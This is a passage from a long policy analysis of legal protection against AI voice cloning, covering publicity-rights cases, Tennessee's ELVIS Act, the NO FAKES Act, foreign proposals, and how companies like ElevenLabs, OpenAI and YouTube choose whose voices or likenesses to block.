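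Requiring fame also helps people know whose voices are protected. An agency can be expected to recognize Tom Waits's voice, but not that of every amateur singer. Without some limit, any performer might face a claim from a stranger with a similar voice, which is the danger Oetken saw for newcomers. Critics of broad publicity rights add that artists work by borrowing from and evoking earlier work, so each new right over a voice or a manner restricts what everyone else can do.

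The opposing argument goes back at least to Melville Nimmer's 1954 article *The Right of Publicity*, which did much to establish the right. Nimmer, a law professor, thought it impractical to draw a line between celebrities and everyone else, so he proposed giving everyone the right, with fame affecting only how much money they could recover. The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning in *Waits* to protect singers who fall short of stardom, though it still required the voice to be widely known.

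Other scholars see more at stake than money. Oetken draws on Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who argues that identity involves "autonomy and dignity interests" that ordinary trademarks don't. The Waits award supports her point, since the jury awarded him more for his hurt feelings than for the value of his services. A private person can be just as distressed to hear their voice say something they never would, and has fewer ways to tell the public it wasn't them.

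Voice cloning also weakens the commercial argument. Lehrman alleges that a clone of his voice was Lovo's default and may have appeared in thousands of projects. If so, his voice was valuable to the company even though its customers didn't know who he was. In the 1980s an advertiser had little reason to imitate an unknown singer when it could hire her cheaply. A cloning company can now copy an unknown speaker's voice from a few minutes of recording and sell the clone indefinitely, in competition with the speaker.

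The concern about fair warning is more persuasive, but requiring proof of copying can address it without any test of fame. Lovo knew whose voices it was selling because it had bought the recordings. A newcomer who merely sounds like Sage has copied nothing and would be safe under that rule. Fame is more useful when there is no recording and the plaintiff has to argue from resemblance alone, as Johansson would have had to and Greene may have to. The better known a voice is, the harder it is to believe that a company didn't notice the likeness. That inference is much weaker when software has produced the voice from a written description, because the voice may resemble a real person whom neither the company's staff nor the description's writer has ever heard.

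## Do newer laws protect people who are not famous?

Midler's rule protects only well-known voices, and New York's privacy statute protects anyone, but only against commercial use. Since 2024, legislators have drafted laws to address synthetic voices, and most of these give everyone a right over their own voice. How much this right helps someone who isn't famous depends on less prominent provisions, such as which toolmakers are liable and how much money a successful plaintiff gets.

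### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act in March 2024, and it took effect that July. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) gives "every individual," famous or not, a property right in the use of their name, photograph, voice or likeness.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. Judge Noonan had read California's statute as excluding imitations, and held that Ford's commercial used Hedwig's voice and not Midler's. Midler could probably have relied on Tennessee's statute. In *The ELVIS Act*, the law firm Latham & Watkins also reads the definition as potentially covering human soundalikes.

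The definition helps Midler, but it could also be used against a singer who naturally sounds like her, because it doesn't require copying or intent to imitate. The singer's main protection is that a defendant must know the use was unauthorised, but a letter from Midler's lawyer might be enough to establish that.

A person can be liable under the act for three kinds of conduct:

- knowingly using someone's voice without consent to advertise, sell or raise money
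- making someone's voice available to the public, knowing that the person hasn't authorised it
- distributing a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person hasn't authorised it

The rule on making a voice public does the most for ordinary people, because it applies even if nobody is selling anything. A girl whose classmate clones her voice and posts the result to humiliate her would have a claim in Tennessee, but not under New York's privacy statute.

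The rule on tools clearly covers a website that offers a generator for one singer's voice. It is less clear whether the rule covers a general service such as ElevenLabs, which copies whatever voice the user uploads. Excluding such a service fits the wording better, because its primary function is to clone voices in general, though a plaintiff could argue that every clone it makes is of a particular, identifiable person.

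If a court took the broader view, a no-generate list could both help and hurt the company. Blocking listed voices would show that the company had tried to prevent unauthorised clones. But if it had logged an upload that scored 0.54 for similarity to Tom Waits's voice, just under a threshold of 0.55, his lawyers would cite the log as evidence that the company knew whose voice it was copying.

The act exempts news, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses, but only to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. It therefore gives satirists little protection beyond what they already had under the Constitution, and they may not find out whether a clip qualifies until a judge decides.

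A victim in Tennessee doesn't always have to pay for a lawsuit, because the state can prosecute some violations. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, says that publishing someone's voice without authorisation is also a Class A misdemeanour, as is distributing a prohibited tool. Either offence can lead to nearly a year in jail, but a prosecutor has to choose to bring the case. In a civil suit, the 2024 act guarantees no minimum award, which makes it less useful to someone whose voice has no market price. It does let a record company sue on behalf of an artist with an exclusive contract, so a signed singer may have a wealthy company paying for the suit.

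### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. Its lead sponsors in the Senate are Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The details below come from the committee's version, which the U.S. Congress published as Calendar No. 446.

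Holland & Knight (2026) summarise the bill as giving a property right to every person, "famous or not". A living person could not sell that right outright, but could license it for up to ten years. The licence would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A child's licence could last no more than five years and would need court approval. These rules matter most to people with little bargaining power. Lovo allegedly obtained Lehrman's recordings by telling him that they were for internal research. Under the bill, such messages would not have amounted to a licence to clone him.

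The bill covers a "digital replica", which it defines as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or likeness. Hedwig's and Carter's performances would not qualify because people sang them. An advertiser imitating Waits could avoid the bill by hiring an impressionist, though Waits could still rely on the older case law.

### Coincidence and fame

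Fame still matters under the bill because of its defence for coincidental resemblance. Suppose a company generates a voice from a written description, uses it in an advertisement, and finds that it sounds just like both a film star and a dental receptionist. The company had never heard either of them speak.

If the receptionist sues, the company can escape liability by showing that the resemblance is purely coincidental. This defence is available only if the person imitated "has not achieved public recognition" or has a voice without commercial value, so the company can't use it against the film star. A disclaimer that any resemblance is accidental doesn't count as evidence of coincidence.

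The star would still have to prove that the company knew the voice was an unauthorised replica, or deliberately avoided finding out. So the company might avoid liability until her lawyers wrote to it, but after that it would be hard to claim it didn't know.

This could have changed the dispute over OpenAI's "Sky". Under Midler's rule, the evidence that OpenAI had cast its actress before approaching Johansson was a strong defence against the charge of deliberate imitation. The bill would not have allowed coincidence as a defence against someone as famous as Johansson, so OpenAI would have had to argue that Sky wasn't readily identifiable as her voice, or that it was an authorised replica of the actress's voice. If the actress was little known, she would have had less protection than Johansson against a coincidental likeness of herself.

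Fame also affects how long the right lasts. Everyone's right continues for ten years after death. The heirs can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show that they have recently made authorised public use of the voice or likeness. A singer's heirs can meet this condition by keeping the albums on sale, but most families have nothing comparable to sell.

### Would the bill make companies keep lists?

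Probably not. A toolmaker would be liable only if its product met one of three tests, all of which concern replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation:

- the company designed the product primarily to make such replicas
- the product has only limited commercial use apart from making them
- the company markets it as a way to make them

An app called "Talk Like Taylor Swift" would fail all three tests. A general cloning service has many other uses, and can pass the third test by advertising carefully. The bill also explicitly provides that merely supplying a tool outside these categories doesn't make a company liable, directly or indirectly, for the replicas that other people publish.

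A cloning service with a carefully maintained list would thus get the same protection as one with no list. The researchers who cloned eight politicians' voices in May 2024 got every clip they wanted from PlayHT and Speechify. The bill would not clearly have required either company to refuse.

A service that lets users publish cloned voices for others to use would have more reason to keep a list. A ready-made Biden voice in a public library is arguably a product for making replicas of a specifically identified person. Lovo's "Kyle Snow" voice is a harder case because Lovo allegedly built it from one man's recordings but never told customers who he was. A court would have to decide whether selling a voice under a false name counts as specifically identifying the person it copies.

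The bill removes one possible reason not to have a list. Voluntarily using a tool to remove or disable access to content would not by itself prove that a company knew about a particular violation. If courts treated a no-generate filter as such a tool, keeping records of similarity scores would carry less legal risk for a company than it might in Tennessee. But to get every service to have a list, a legislature would have to require screening or make toolmakers liable for at least some of their users' clones.

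### Notices and fingerprints

The bill's main duties fall on the websites where people post the clips. Suppose that the girl whose classmate cloned her voice finds the clip on a video site:

1. She sends the site a signed notice that identifies her and the clip, gives her contact details, and states her good-faith belief that the clip is an unauthorised replica and that no exemption applies. She doesn't need a lawyer or any proof that she is well known.
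2. The site removes the clip as soon as is technologically and practically feasible, and tells both her and the classmate.
3. The site also removes copies uploaded later if they match the clip's digital fingerprint.
4. The classmate can send a counter-notice claiming a mistake or an exemption. If the site decides to restore the clip, it must wait at least 14 days, and it can't restore it if she sues in the meantime.

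A digital fingerprint is a label computed from a file. The bill requires it to be specific enough for the site to be "effectively certain" that it won't mistake one piece of material for another. The methods it mentions include a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. A classmate could defeat the hash by trimming a second of silence from the file. Sites may choose a method that tolerates small changes, like the ones that recognise a song from a noisy recording.

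Either kind of fingerprint can identify the clip but not the speaker. If the classmate types a new sentence and generates another clip in the same voice, the fingerprint will be different and the girl will have to send another notice. A speaker embedding would probably link the two clips, but it would also match some innocent people who sound like her. The bill's approach misses many matches in order to avoid nearly all false ones. That tradeoff is reasonable for a site that handles millions of uploads, but the victim has to search for each new clip herself.

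The fingerprint duty applies to sites that mainly offer public access to users' uploads, and to some music services. Search engines and cloud storage companies that join the scheme have to act only on the specific material or link in a notice. Under the bill as introduced, online services otherwise had no duty to monitor for replicas.

### The argument over satire

Supporters argue that the bill already protects satire. *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, from the RIAA, the trade body for American record companies, lists satire and news reporting among the uses the bill expressly protects. A politician who wants a parody removed has to consider in good faith whether an exemption applies. Failing to do so counts as a knowing misrepresentation, and the politician would owe the satirist at least $25,000 for each such notice. The satirist can also file a counter-notice asking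 for the clip to be restored. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, explains that the sponsors added this procedure to protect free speech. Supporters also say the bill is needed because existing law leaves many people with no quick way to remove a convincing fake.

Critics doubt that the exemption would protect satirists in practice. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Several provisions support this concern. Satire has to be "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest, which a court could interpret narrowly. Labelling a clip as AI-generated is no defence. A politician can sign a notice electronically,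 but a satirist who objects must sign before a notary and give an address and phone number, which the politician will receive. The clip then stays offline for at least two weeks, by which time a joke about a debate may no longer be topical.

The satire exemption would probably work well in court, but few takedown disputes get that far. A cautious site will remove a joke, because under the bill it owes the creator nothing for doing so. If it keeps the clip up and a court later finds that the clip wasn't satire, it owes at least $25,000. The bill limits a site's liability to the actual harm if the site reasonably believed that a clip wasn't a digital replica. But a convincing imitation of a president clearly is one, so this limit wouldn't help a site that had misjudged whether the clip was satire.

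The same dispute has held up the bill in the Senate. On 30 September 2026, Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he questioned whether the bill could outlaw satire from sites like The Onion, or AI-generated videos like those Trump shares. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

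### Who could afford to sue?

The NO FAKES Act would help ordinary people most through its minimum awards. A plaintiff could claim either the actual harm plus the defendant's profits from the replica, or a fixed sum, whichever is greater:

| Who published the replica or kept it online | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
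| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other company | $25,000 per work |

Waits could prove that his services were worth $100,000. A schoolgirl can't prove what her voice is worth, but the bill wouldn't require her to. A site that ignored the takedown rules would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 copies or displays of one clip. A losing defendant would also have to pay her reasonable legal fees, while she would have to pay the defendant's only if she had sued in bad faith. A lawyer might therefore take her case without charging her upfront if the defendant had money.

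She would have three years to sue from when she discovered the clip, or should have discovered it, compared with one year from publication under New York's statute. If the classmate had posted anonymously, she could ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering the site to identify him. A politician could use the same procedure to identify an anonymous critic.

The bill would probably not cover a swindler who phones a grandmother in her grandson's voice, although Blackburn has presented it as a tool against online scams. It applies to replicas that someone displays, distributes or communicates publicly, and a call to one person is unlikely to count as public. Tennessee's act may go further, because it covers using a voice to solicit donations from "any person other than such individual", and a plea for bail money might count as soliciting a donation.

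Under either measure, the claim would belong to the grandson, because the voice is his. The grandmother lost the money, but she would have to rely on fraud law. Both would first have to find the caller, and they couldn't collect even a large fixed award from somebody they can't identify.

### Denmark and Britain

In July 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to give everyone the right to object when somebody publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or other personal characteristics without consent. Performers would also be able to object to digital imitations of their performances. A plumber could therefore object to a fake of his speaking voice, and a musician could object both to a fake of hers and to a fake concert recording.

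The draft also treated the dead more equally than the American bill did. It protected everyone for 50 years after death, even if the heirs had no commercial use for the person's likeness. It made an exception for satire and parody. Like the NO FAKES Act, the draft dealt mainly with sharing imitations with the public, so it gave a voice-cloning company little reason to screen uploads.

English law gives people no general right over their voices. A celebrity can sue for passing off, which means misleading customers about who made or endorsed a product. The singer Rihanna won such a case in 2015 over T-shirts that carried her photograph. But most people could not bring this claim, because the claimant must have a commercial reputation that the defendant has exploited.

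In August 2026, campaigners in Britain called for a statutory right over one's voice that would require the developer to prove consent. That requirement could matter more than how the right is worded. David Greene, for instance, can't see which recordings Google used to make NotebookLM's voice. Under such a rule, he might need to show only that the voice was recognisably his, and Google would then have to produce an agreement with the speaker.

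A developer that had hired an actor could easily show that the speaker had consented, unlike one that had taken recordings from the internet. The rule would be harder to apply to a voice generated from a written description, because there is no particular speaker to ask for consent. A stranger who happened to sound like the generated voice might demand proof that doesn't exist. Parliament would need to give developers a way to show that they hadn't copied anybody, perhaps through records of how they made the voice.

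Such a rule would also encourage toolmakers to ask for consent before cloning any voice. They would have less reason to keep a no-generate list, because a person's absence from the list doesn't prove that they consented.

### Voice trademarks

Taylor Swift and Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, have sought trademark protection for their voices rather than wait for new laws. A sound can be a trademark, like the three-note chime of the American broadcaster NBC.

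A trademark owner registers a particular sign for particular goods or services. If Swift held a trademark in a recording of herself introducing an album, she would have a strong case against a company that used a close copy to sell music. She could also show the registration certificate to an online shop or video site, which might act on it faster than on an argument about publicity rights.

A registered recording, however, contains only a few of the words a clone could say. If a user made a clone of Swift's voice read a different sentence, she would have to persuade a court that listeners would still take the voice for her trademark. She would usually also have to show that somebody was using it in trade in a way likely to confuse customers. A trademark is therefore a poor defence against the fakes a prime minister has most reason to fear, such as a hoax in which Meloni appears to announce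 a war, because they aren't made to sell anything.

Trademark law is harder for unknown people to use. Even Lehrman and Sage, who earned their living from their voices, lost their trademark claims, and a schoolgirl doesn't use her voice to sell anything. A trademark also costs money to register and renew, and the owner can lose it by not using it in business. Swift has products, licensing deals and lawyers, so these burdens are small for her.

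A company could take names for its no-generate list from a register of voice trademarks. The list would then consist of people who had applied and paid, so it would favour the famous even more than lists that companies draw up themselves.

### Banning a kind of content instead

The European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, since 2 December 2026. Unlike the measures above, the ban applies no matter who is in the photograph, so people who are not famous have the same protection as celebrities, and nobody needs to register.

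The EU ban also acts earlier, because it is aimed at the tools that make the images, whereas the NO FAKES Act would let a victim demand removal once a replica was online. Public authorities enforce the AI Act, so protection doesn't depend on whether the victim can afford a lawyer. To comply, a company has to recognise requests for sexual images of real people, but it doesn't have to recognise anyone's face, so its errors don't increase with every name added to a list.

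Cruz's own law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, takes a similar approach to publication. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. When Cruz objected to Blackburn's bill, he described the Take It Down Act as the only major AI bill that the current Congress had made law. People can agree on such a ban more easily because few would defend a fake nude of a classmate as satire.

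Voices are harder to protect in this way, because the words in most harmful voice clips are not objectionable in themselves. A real grandson might say "I've had an accident and I need money," and "Save your vote for November" would be legitimate advice in some elections. The harm comes from the speaker's false identity, so a filter that checks only the words would miss it. A content rule could stop a service from generating sexual audio in a real person's voice, but to block a fake plea for money, the service still needs to know whose voice it is copying, or whether that person agreed.

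## Who is put on the lists, and who decides?

Voice-cloning companies decide whose voices to block, since even a law that gives everyone a right over their voice doesn't specify who should be on a list. ElevenLabs, which runs the best-known list, has changed its description of who belongs on it several times since 2024.

### What ElevenLabs has disclosed

In an early version of its help page, ElevenLabs said the list covered "political figures", including those "actively involved in presidential elections in the US and UK". Britain has no presidential elections, so the company presumably meant candidates for prime minister. Just before the US election in November 2024, ElevenLabs was blocking the voices of "hundreds" of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities. The help page now refers to "prominent public figures", and the company's safety page refers to "celebrity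 and other high risk voices".

The stated purpose is still to prevent people from using AI voices to fabricate misleading content. That is a good reason to list a president but a weaker one to list an actor, since someone who clones an actor's voice may only want to avoid paying the actor, which was Midler's complaint against Ford. ElevenLabs doesn't explain "high risk", which could also include people who aren't famous, such as an election official or a finance director whose voice could authorise a bank transfer.

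ElevenLabs doesn't publish the names, the threshold, any test results or a procedure for appeals. A politician who wants to know whether the list covers her would have to try to clone her own voice, and the company says it takes action against users who try to generate blocked voices. Outsiders learned that the list omitted three leading EU politicians only because researchers tried to clone their voices.

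Keeping the threshold secret makes some sense, because an impostor who knew it could alter a recording until it scored just below. Keeping the names secret achieves less, since anyone can check a name with a single upload. ElevenLabs could at least publish a rule, such as "every candidate for national office in these countries", so that people could point out gaps before an election. On its help page, ElevenLabs says only that it is evaluating some additional voices and wants to work with industry partners when it addresses why it doesn't add more.

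### Asking to be left out

A company that chooses whom to list based on risk can protect people who have never heard of the list, but it has to decide who matters. OpenAI tried to avoid that decision when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. Its earlier DALL·E models had blocked pictures of all public figures. The new policy allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, though OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that the change could help educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

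Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company didn't want to be the arbiter of who is "important enough", according to BGR. Her argument is fair, but an opt-out moves the work to the person depicted, who has to know the list exists and repeat the request at every company. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, made a related objection to OpenAI's video app Sora, telling NPR that rightsholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material (Michigan Public, 2025).

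OpenAI offered the opt-out to anyone its models could depict. An image model working from a name alone can depict only people who appear often in its training data, which keeps such a list fairly short. A voice-cloning model can copy anyone from an uploaded sample, so the same offer would cover everyone, and the list could grow until it blocked too many people who are not on it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still keeps its opt-out list. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes automated checks on prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images, meant to stop harmful deepfakes of real people, but doesn't mention an opt-out.

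### Negotiating with the company

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with sound, at the end of September 2025. New users of the app recorded their faces and voices and chose whether others could put them in videos, but historical figures had no such choice. Within three weeks of the release, users had made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and saying racist things, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025).

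On 16 October, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that Sora would no longer generate videos of him. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025) reported that other estates could ask for a block.

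Four days later, OpenAI settled a different complaint. Its policy required living people to opt in, but users had still generated the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and face. He complained to SAG-AFTRA, and OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, the union and the talent agencies. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails. The statement, which Geek Therapy reposted as *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), promises all "artists, performers, and individuals" a say in whether users can simulate them.

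It doesn't explain how OpenAI would enforce that promise. To follow an opt-in rule, a generator has to recognise that a voice belongs to a real person who hasn't agreed, even if it has no sample of that person on file. A prompt may identify Cranston by including his name or the title of his best-known series, but a prompt that happens to produce a private person's voice contains no such clue.

Cranston and the King estate got results within weeks because they had a union, agents or lawyers, and OpenAI was facing bad publicity. An unknown actor formally had the same right but much less leverage. The agreements also concerned a single product, Sora, so estates may have to negotiate again whenever a company releases a new generator. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*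 (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure to a shortage of computing power and a narrower focus, so the disputes probably didn't cause it.

### Enrolling a face or a voice

YouTube lets people add themselves to a system called likeness detection. It isn't a no-generate list, because it searches finished videos and can't stop anyone from making one, but it shows what enrolment would ask of people. YouTube's help page and Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, describe the process:

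1. An adult who owns or manages a channel agrees to a biometric search and submits a government-issued photo ID and a short selfie video. Verification takes up to five days.
2. YouTube turns the selfie and pictures from the person's own videos into a template of the face.
3. It compares each new upload with the enrolled templates once. It doesn't search older videos.
4. The person reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove a video. Since August 2026, they have also been able to file a claim that blocks it.
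5. The uploader can dispute the claim on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody used AI, or that the person doesn't appear in it.

YouTube gave famous people access to its deepfake detection tool first. Its first named testers, in April 2025, included MrBeast. It opened the tool to members of its revenue-sharing programme that October, to some politicians and journalists in March 2026, and to all adult creators in May. YouTube wouldn't tell reporters who was in the political pilot, or whether Donald Trump was, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). The participants know they are enrolled, whereas people on ElevenLabs' list may not know they are on it.

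Sources disagree about when YouTube extended the tool to voices. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reported in September that YouTube had added voice matching as an extra layer to make its matches more accurate. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) said that voice would come later. Voice matching that only supplements a face search may not help when a video contains only the person's voice. On 4 December, YouTube began rolling out a separate tool that finds AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*).

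YouTube's ID requirement has annoyed creators, according to TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool*, but a no-generate list with open enrolment would need a similar check. Without one, a man could enrol his ex-wife's voice out of spite and stop her from cloning it herself.

### Politicians and satire

YouTube can review a whole video before deciding whether it is parody. Its vice president for public policy, Leslie Miller, said that clear parody of a world leader is "likely to stay up", according to Techyes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. A cloning service that screens the voice sample has to decide before the user enters a script, so it can't judge whether the result will be parody.

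The argument for blocking even satirical imitations of politicians' voices is that audio is easily separated from its context. A sketch may open with a caption or a laughing audience, but someone who receives a ten-second clip of it in a group chat hears only the president's voice. Satirists can also hire an impressionist, write the joke down or draw a cartoon. But amateurs may not be able to afford an impressionist, and politicians are the people the public most needs to be free to mock. An AI company that wants government contracts or friendly regulation also has a reason to give politicians more protection than they need.

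A service could let approved satirists clone a listed politician's voice if it checked each script. ElevenLabs already has human reviewers and software that identifies political content. But its staff would decide which jokes count as satire, and they would probably be cautious. Blocking seems easiest to justify for current office-holders and candidates in the weeks before a vote, when a correction may come too late. It is harder to justify for a president who left office ten years ago.

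### Other hard cases

A temporary entry on the list would help people who are briefly in the news, such as a bystander who films a police shooting and gives one television interview. For the next fortnight, a hoaxer has both a clean recording of her voice and a reason to use it. To offer such entries, the company would have to follow the news in every country, store measurements of people's voices without asking them, and decide when to delete the measurements. Having each entry expire after three months unless the person renews it would limit the intrusion.

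**The dead.** Fake recordings of King can still hurt his children and mislead people about what he said. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. But an estate can use its control to suppress criticism, or to sell the voice for purposes the person would have hated. California gives heirs rights for 70 years after a public figure's death, so a company that follows the heirs' wishes may restrict satirists and historians for decades. Dead people whose families don't know about the list would get no protection.

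**Children.** OpenAI banned photorealistic pictures of famous minors without requiring anyone to request protection. Under-18s can't enrol in YouTube's tool. A list of children's voices would quickly go out of date as their voices changed, and it would hold sensitive data about people too young to consent. A service could instead refuse any sample that sounds like a child. This needs no list, but it would block sick children who want to preserve their own voices, and some adults who sound young.

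A name filter can't distinguish between people who share a name, so a company should ask for a voice sample with each opt-out request and use the name only as supporting evidence.

**Some listed people may want a clone of their own voice.** ElevenLabs says it has helped lawmakers "reclaim their voices", including Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia congresswoman who could no longer speak clearly because of a neurological disease. In such cases, a company can exempt an approved account from the block if it verifies who controls the account and prevents staff or a former agent from using it after permission ends.

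ElevenLabs and Meta are competing to put celebrity voices into consumer products, according to WBIW's *The Voice Conundrum* (2026). A company that sells voice licences has a commercial reason to list the stars it signs, because a licensed voice is worth more if nobody can clone it for free. The stars benefit too, but a list with a few hundred places could fill up with the company's business partners instead of the people most at risk.

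### Three ways to choose

A company could choose names by expected harm, by legal entitlement or by request. To choose by expected harm, it would compare the number of clones an entry stops with the number of innocent customers it blocks. At a threshold of 0.55, the bell-curve estimate is that one entry wrongly blocks about two in every 100,000 innocent uploads. If stopping one clone is worth 20 wrongful blocks, the entry is worthwhile when somebody tries to clone that person slightly more than once per million uploads.

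A head of state would pass this test easily. A candidate for town council might pass it in the week before the vote and fail it for the rest of the year. Almost no private citizen would pass, because nobody can predict which of millions of people a swindler will pick. The three principles give these people, and a working voice actor, different treatment:

| Person | Expected harm | Legal entitlement | Request |
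|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Listed, even against their wishes | Protected in Tennessee like anyone else, but satire and news may be exempt | Listed if their office asks |
| Local candidate | Listed near the vote | Same as the head of state | Listed if the campaign knows about the list |
| Working voice actor | Borderline, since the main harm is lost income | Strong claim in New York if somebody sells the voice | Listed, with exceptions for licensed clones |
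| Private citizen | Not listed | Protected in Tennessee, with little protection in Britain | Listed, but few will ask |

The conflict is sharpest when a head of state enjoys AI videos of himself and never asks for a block. A fake announcement of war could cause a panic and harm the people who believe it, so his preference shouldn't settle the matter. A voice actor may ask for a block because a clone of her voice could take away her livelihood, even though it is unlikely to endanger the public. She may also want to license her voice to an AI company on her own terms. SAG-AFTRA has an agreement with Ethovox, a company owned and managed by voice actors, for performers who want to license their voices for the general AI voice model it is building. SAG-AFTRA says the agreement ensures fair pay.

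Legal entitlement is the hardest principle to turn into a list. The list would have to include everyone in places where the law protects everyone, and it would be nearly empty in Britain, at least until campaigns such as Save Our Voices succeed. More than 80 performers back that campaign, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). Legal protection also usually depends on how a voice is used, which a service can't yet know when it checks a sample.

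The principles work better if each one governs a different decision. A company could use expected harm to choose a small group to list without asking them, and accept as many requests from others as its matcher can handle. The law could then guide exceptions and appeals, though the company would still be judging its own choices.

### A regulator or a court

A regulator could publish the criteria, test error rates and require every service in the country to comply. It could also use the official list of candidates instead of choosing individuals itself, which would protect challengers and incumbents equally. But the United States has roughly half a million elected officials. By the bell-curve estimate, a list that long would miss about three in five copies if it were set to wrongly block only 1% of innocent users, so the regulator would have to limit the list to higher offices or to the weeks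 before each election.

The political risk is more serious. An agency whose head owes the job to the president could protect the president's voice and neglect his opponents', or define satire narrowly. In the United States, satirists would probably use the First Amendment to challenge a government order to block imitations of a politician's voice, whereas a private company is generally free to refuse any request. A regulator would have fewer opportunities for abuse if it set standards for testing and appeals but did not decide which people to list.

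Courts are more independent, and they can hear both sides and consider intent. But lawsuits can take years, and a ruling that protects one plaintiff doesn't create a list for the whole industry. Courts would be more useful for exceptional orders, such as making a service block the voice of a woman whose stalker keeps cloning it, and for appeals by customers whom a service has wrongly refused. For most customers, though, a small tribunal that could rule within days would be better than a lawsuit.

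### A shared registry

ElevenLabs' interest in working with industry partners suggests another option, a registry shared by many companies. A person would enrol once instead of at every service, and an impostor blocked by one company would also be blocked by the next. Small companies could protect people without building their own lists.

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, does something similar for intimate images. A victim's own device computes a hash of the picture, and only the hash goes to the participating companies. This wouldn't work for voices, because two recordings of the same person produce completely different hashes. The registry would need speaker embeddings, which stay similar across recordings of the same person. Companies with different embedding models would need different embeddings, so the registry would have to store a set for each model or keep the original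 recordings to compute new ones.

A store of voice recordings or embeddings would attract thieves, and people can't change a stolen voice as they would a password. The recordings would be ideal material for cloning, and some cloning systems can produce speech from an embedding alone. Anyone who held the embeddings could also search phone calls or protest videos for the people enrolled. A registry would spread mistakes as well, since a customer who naturally sounds like a listed person might be refused by every member. It would need an appeals process that all members accept, and it still couldn't stop people who run a model on their own computers.

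The law on biometric data favours enrolment over lists that a company draws up itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, generally requiring their explicit consent or another specific legal basis. Illinois requires a written release before a private company collects a voiceprint, and people can sue for at least $1,000 over a violation. People can sign a release when they enrol, but a politician whom a company lists without asking has not signed one. Her speeches are public, but she has not published a voiceprint. Whether an embedding counts as a voiceprint may depend on how the company uses it.

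Enrolment only partly solves the problem, because the service also has to measure the voice in every upload to compare it with the list. YouTube relies on consent for enrolled people and on its "legitimate interests" for everyone else whose face it scans, and says it discards the others' data immediately. It keeps an enrolled person's template for up to three years after they last signed in. A voice registry could follow the same rules. It could also let each company make the comparisons on its own computers, so that customers' recordings never reached the registry. But every company would then hold a copy of the enrolled embeddings, giving thieves more places to steal them from.

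## Do the lists leave ordinary victims unprotected?

Few private citizens are likely to be on a no-generate list, however a company or registry chooses its names. Critics can therefore object that the lists protect the people who need them least. A president has lawyers and a press office, and can deny a fake recording on television within the hour. A student's voice matches nobody on the list, so the service will clone it for an impostor, who can then call the student's grandmother and ask for bail money. The student may not learn about the call until she has paid.

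The list's mistakes also harm unlisted people. A service can wrongly block them when they happen to sound like somebody famous, even though the list does nothing to stop others from copying their own voices.

In 2023, Philadelphia lawyer Gary Schildhorn told a Senate panel about a typical scam call. He heard what sounded like his son, in tears, saying he had been in a car accident with a pregnant woman and was in jail (Axios, *AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025). Schildhorn was about to wire money to a man posing as his son's attorney when his real son phoned. If an impostor used a commercial service to clone the son's voice, a no-generate list would have prevented it only if the son had been listed.

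### Who loses money, and to whom

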